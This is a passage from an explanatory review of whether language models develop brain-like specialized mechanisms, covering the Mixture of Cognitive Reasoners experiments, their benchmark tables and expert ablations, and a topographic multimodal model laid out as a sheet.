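The six models aren't independent of each other either, because they are all transformers trained on large collections of mostly similar text. Their patterns of overlap between tasks agree well, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.70 (1 would mean that two models rank all the pairs of tasks identically). The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but the six together provide little more evidence for a general principle than one would.

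Networks that never learned from text provide more independent evidence. Han and colleagues cite an image network that split into one part for faces and another for objects, and small recurrent networks in which groups of neurons were each active in only one task. These results support the idea that training on different tasks can produce specialization, but they don't show that an intelligent system would tend to separate language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning in particular.

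Those four domains came from brain research, but someone who knew nothing about the brain might also separate sums from questions about feelings. A model could therefore match these domains without being especially brain-like.

Cases where the brain's grouping is less obvious are more informative. Computer code has words and a syntax, but in people it mainly engages the multiple demand network, as arithmetic does. In the models, code tasks also shared neurons with arithmetic, which supports the comparison with the brain. This support is limited because several of the code tasks require predicting the number a short program will print, which is partly arithmetic. A stronger test would check whether the brain's grouping predicts the shared neurons better than other sensible groupings of the same tasks.

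### Building the experts in

If separate mechanisms help with functional competence, as Mahowald and colleagues expected, a model with more separation should reason better. Researchers can test this by dividing a model on purpose.

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, did this with five small language models, the largest with three billion parameters. They copied every transformer block four times and called the copies experts. At each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one expert, so a token passes through about as many weights as in the original model, although the whole model is much larger.

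Three of the experts correspond to the language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks. The fourth, the "world" expert, corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people rest, remember or imagine, and helps them connect events over long stretches of a story.

The training had three stages:

1. The researchers trained the experts on 3,055 problems with step-by-step answers, most of which OpenAI's o1 model had written. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each phrase with one of the four experts, and only that expert processed the phrase. No set of problems was specifically for language, so the language expert learned from whichever phrases GPT-4o gave it.
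2. They froze the experts and trained only the router, on the same problems.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples, with no labels and nothing to keep the experts specialized.

The experts remained specialized after the third stage. Arithmetic problems still went mostly to the logic expert and social ones to the social expert. In early layers most tokens went to the language expert, and in later layers more went to the other experts, although the training did not require this order. Han and colleagues found something similar in ordinary models, where only the language neurons were present in substantial numbers in the early layers.

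This division of labour differs from Han and colleagues'. They gave physical reasoning its own domain, while the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners assigned physics problems mostly to the logic expert's training set and questions about everyday objects to the world expert's. Both divisions draw on brain research, and both gave results that the researchers considered brain-like, so success with one doesn't show that it is the only natural division.

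### Benchmark scores

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared each model with two baselines trained on the same total amount of data. One was the ordinary, undivided model. The other had four copies of each block and a router, but no training to specialize the copies. The table shows the two Llama models' accuracy in per cent, with averages calculated from the listed scores.

| Test | 1B, ordinary | 1B, unguided copies | 1B, cognitive experts | 3B, ordinary | 3B, unguided copies | 3B, cognitive experts |
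|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.8 | 30.5 | 34.7 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| Minerva Math (harder mathematics) | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 14.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 29.7 | 27.1 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 30.4 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 42.0 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 64.3 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 33.7 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 42.9 | 41.3 | 43.3 |
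| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 58.4 | 56.2 | 54.7 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.8 | 71.3 | 73.1 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Average | 41.5 | 38.8 | 40.1 | 53.4 | 51.1 | 52.2 |

The ordinary model did better than the one with cognitive experts on seven of the eight tests at both sizes. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, including both for GSM8K, but others are not, such as the 3.2 points on MMLU for the larger model. The smaller model with cognitive experts did reliably better than the ordinary one on MMLU, by 1.5 points.

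The paper's abstract says the model "outperforms or matches comparable baselines", which best fits the comparison with unguided copies. The cognitive experts beat those copies on six of the eight tests at each size. Splitting the model lowered scores by two to three points on average, and the specialized training recovered about half of that. In the two smallest models (135 and 360 million parameters), the experts had no average advantage even over unguided copies.

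It's also unclear whether the recovery depends on a brain-like division. The unguided router had to learn on its own where to send each token, while the specialized one had its own training stage and started with experts that already differed. Any sensible set of labels might have helped as much. AlKhamissi and colleagues say their method would work with other divisions, such as technical fields or natural languages, so they could test this by training a model with experts for school subjects.

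The result was more favourable after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. The version with cognitive experts then averaged 26.8% on the first four tests, against 25.4% for the ordinary one-billion-parameter Llama model. For an OLMo model of the same size, the averages were 31.0% with cognitive experts and 30.1% without. These comparisons left out the unguided copies, so the small gains could come from the extra weights.

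Building in specialized parts did not reliably make these models reason better than ordinary ones. That is some evidence against the idea that more separation improves reasoning, but only weak evidence against the original hypothesis, because the ordinary models may already have had separate mechanisms inside their blocks. In that case, the experts would have added little.

### Removing an expert

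The experts made the models easier to interpret. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on both mathematics tests, while removing the social expert raised them slightly. On MMLU and BBH, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several.

Part of this selectivity may come from how often the model uses each expert. The router sends many tokens of a mathematics problem to the logic expert and few to the social expert, so removing the logic expert disrupts far more of the processing. A fairer comparison would disable each expert for the same number of tokens.

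Removing the language expert substantially lowered scores on most tests, as expected if later experts depend on its early processing. The researchers didn't give the damaged models a grammar test, so they haven't shown a double dissociation between language and reasoning, even in a model built to separate them.

Removing experts also changes the style of an answer. A model's advice became more analytical and less sympathetic with only the language and logic experts, and more sympathetic with only the language and social experts. AlKhamissi and colleagues give a few examples of this but don't measure how reliably it works.

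These models are also a useful check on functional localizers, because the researchers know which expert should contain which units. For each localizer, they selected the 10% of units that responded most selectively to its contrast. The multiple demand localizer picked out mainly units in the logic expert, as expected. The language localizer picked out mainly units in the language expert in early layers, but in the world expert in later ones. The theory of mind localizer was poor at finding the social expert, though it did better in the larger model. Its failure in an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that the model has no specialized part for social reasoning.

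The training also failed to produce specialized experts in some models. When the researchers copied only the feed-forward layers and let all the experts share attention, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters still specialized, but models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion did not. If training on varied text strongly favoured this division, the larger models should have kept it after being pushed so strongly towards it. But each expert is a whole layer with thousands of neurons, so individual neurons within these models' experts could still be specialized.

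### A model laid out as a sheet

The brain's networks also have locations, because nearby neurons tend to respond to similar things. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) gave a model this property. They started with a version of Qwen2.5 that accepts text, images and sound, and placed the units of all its layers on one flat sheet. Each unit is a coordinate of a layer's output after a learned linear map.

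They then trained the model on 4,364 videos with an added spatial loss:

spatial loss = ½ (1 − corr(r_ij, d_ij))

For two units i and j, r_ij is the correlation between their activity, and d_ij is their closeness, defined as 1 / (1 + their distance on the sheet). The loss is 0 if r_ij and d_ij have a perfect positive correlation across pairs of units, and 0.5 if they are uncorrelated. Minimizing the loss groups units with similar activity together.

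The researchers used three localizers on the part of the sheet that processes text. They measured selectivity with d′, the difference between the average responses to two kinds of input divided by how much the responses vary. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, d′ determines the chance that a random item of the preferred kind produces a stronger response than a random item of the other kind.

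| Localizer | Contrast | d′ | Chance of a stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences and non-words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Multiple demand | Arithmetic and story questions | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs and false photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

The theory of mind region is barely selective, since 50% would mean no preference. The multiple demand region is clearly selective, but this version of the localizer compares arithmetic with questions about stories, so the units may respond to numbers rather than to difficulty.

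A twin model trained on the same videos without the spatial loss had selective units in similar numbers and of similar strength, but they were scattered across the sheet. This suggests that the spatial loss clustered the selective units rather than creating them. Its effect was weaker for these three localizers than for vision and hearing, probably because the training used videos rather than written text.

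Clustering had no measurable effect on performance. On a test that combines images, sound and text, the topographic model scored 43.8%, its twin 43.7% and the original model 43.4%. Similar scores were expected because the researchers had trained the topographic model to reproduce the original's video captions.

The clusters do make it easier to imitate experiments that stimulate or suppress one patch of the brain. Suppressing the most face-selective units in the model's visual part almost eliminated its ability to identify faces but largely spared its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that localizers allow similar interventions in ordinary models. They did not suppress the language, multiple demand or theory of mind regions or, as Han and colleagues point out, test whether these regions overlap. So it isn't known whether the model needs them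 for different abilities.

Testing whether separation helps reasoning requires comparing a model that has it with one that lacks it. Neither project did this, because the ordinary models they used for comparison may already have separate mechanisms. A more direct experiment would penalize a model during training whenever grammar and reasoning relied on different neurons. If separation helps reasoning, that model should reason worse than one trained with an equally strong but unrelated penalty.
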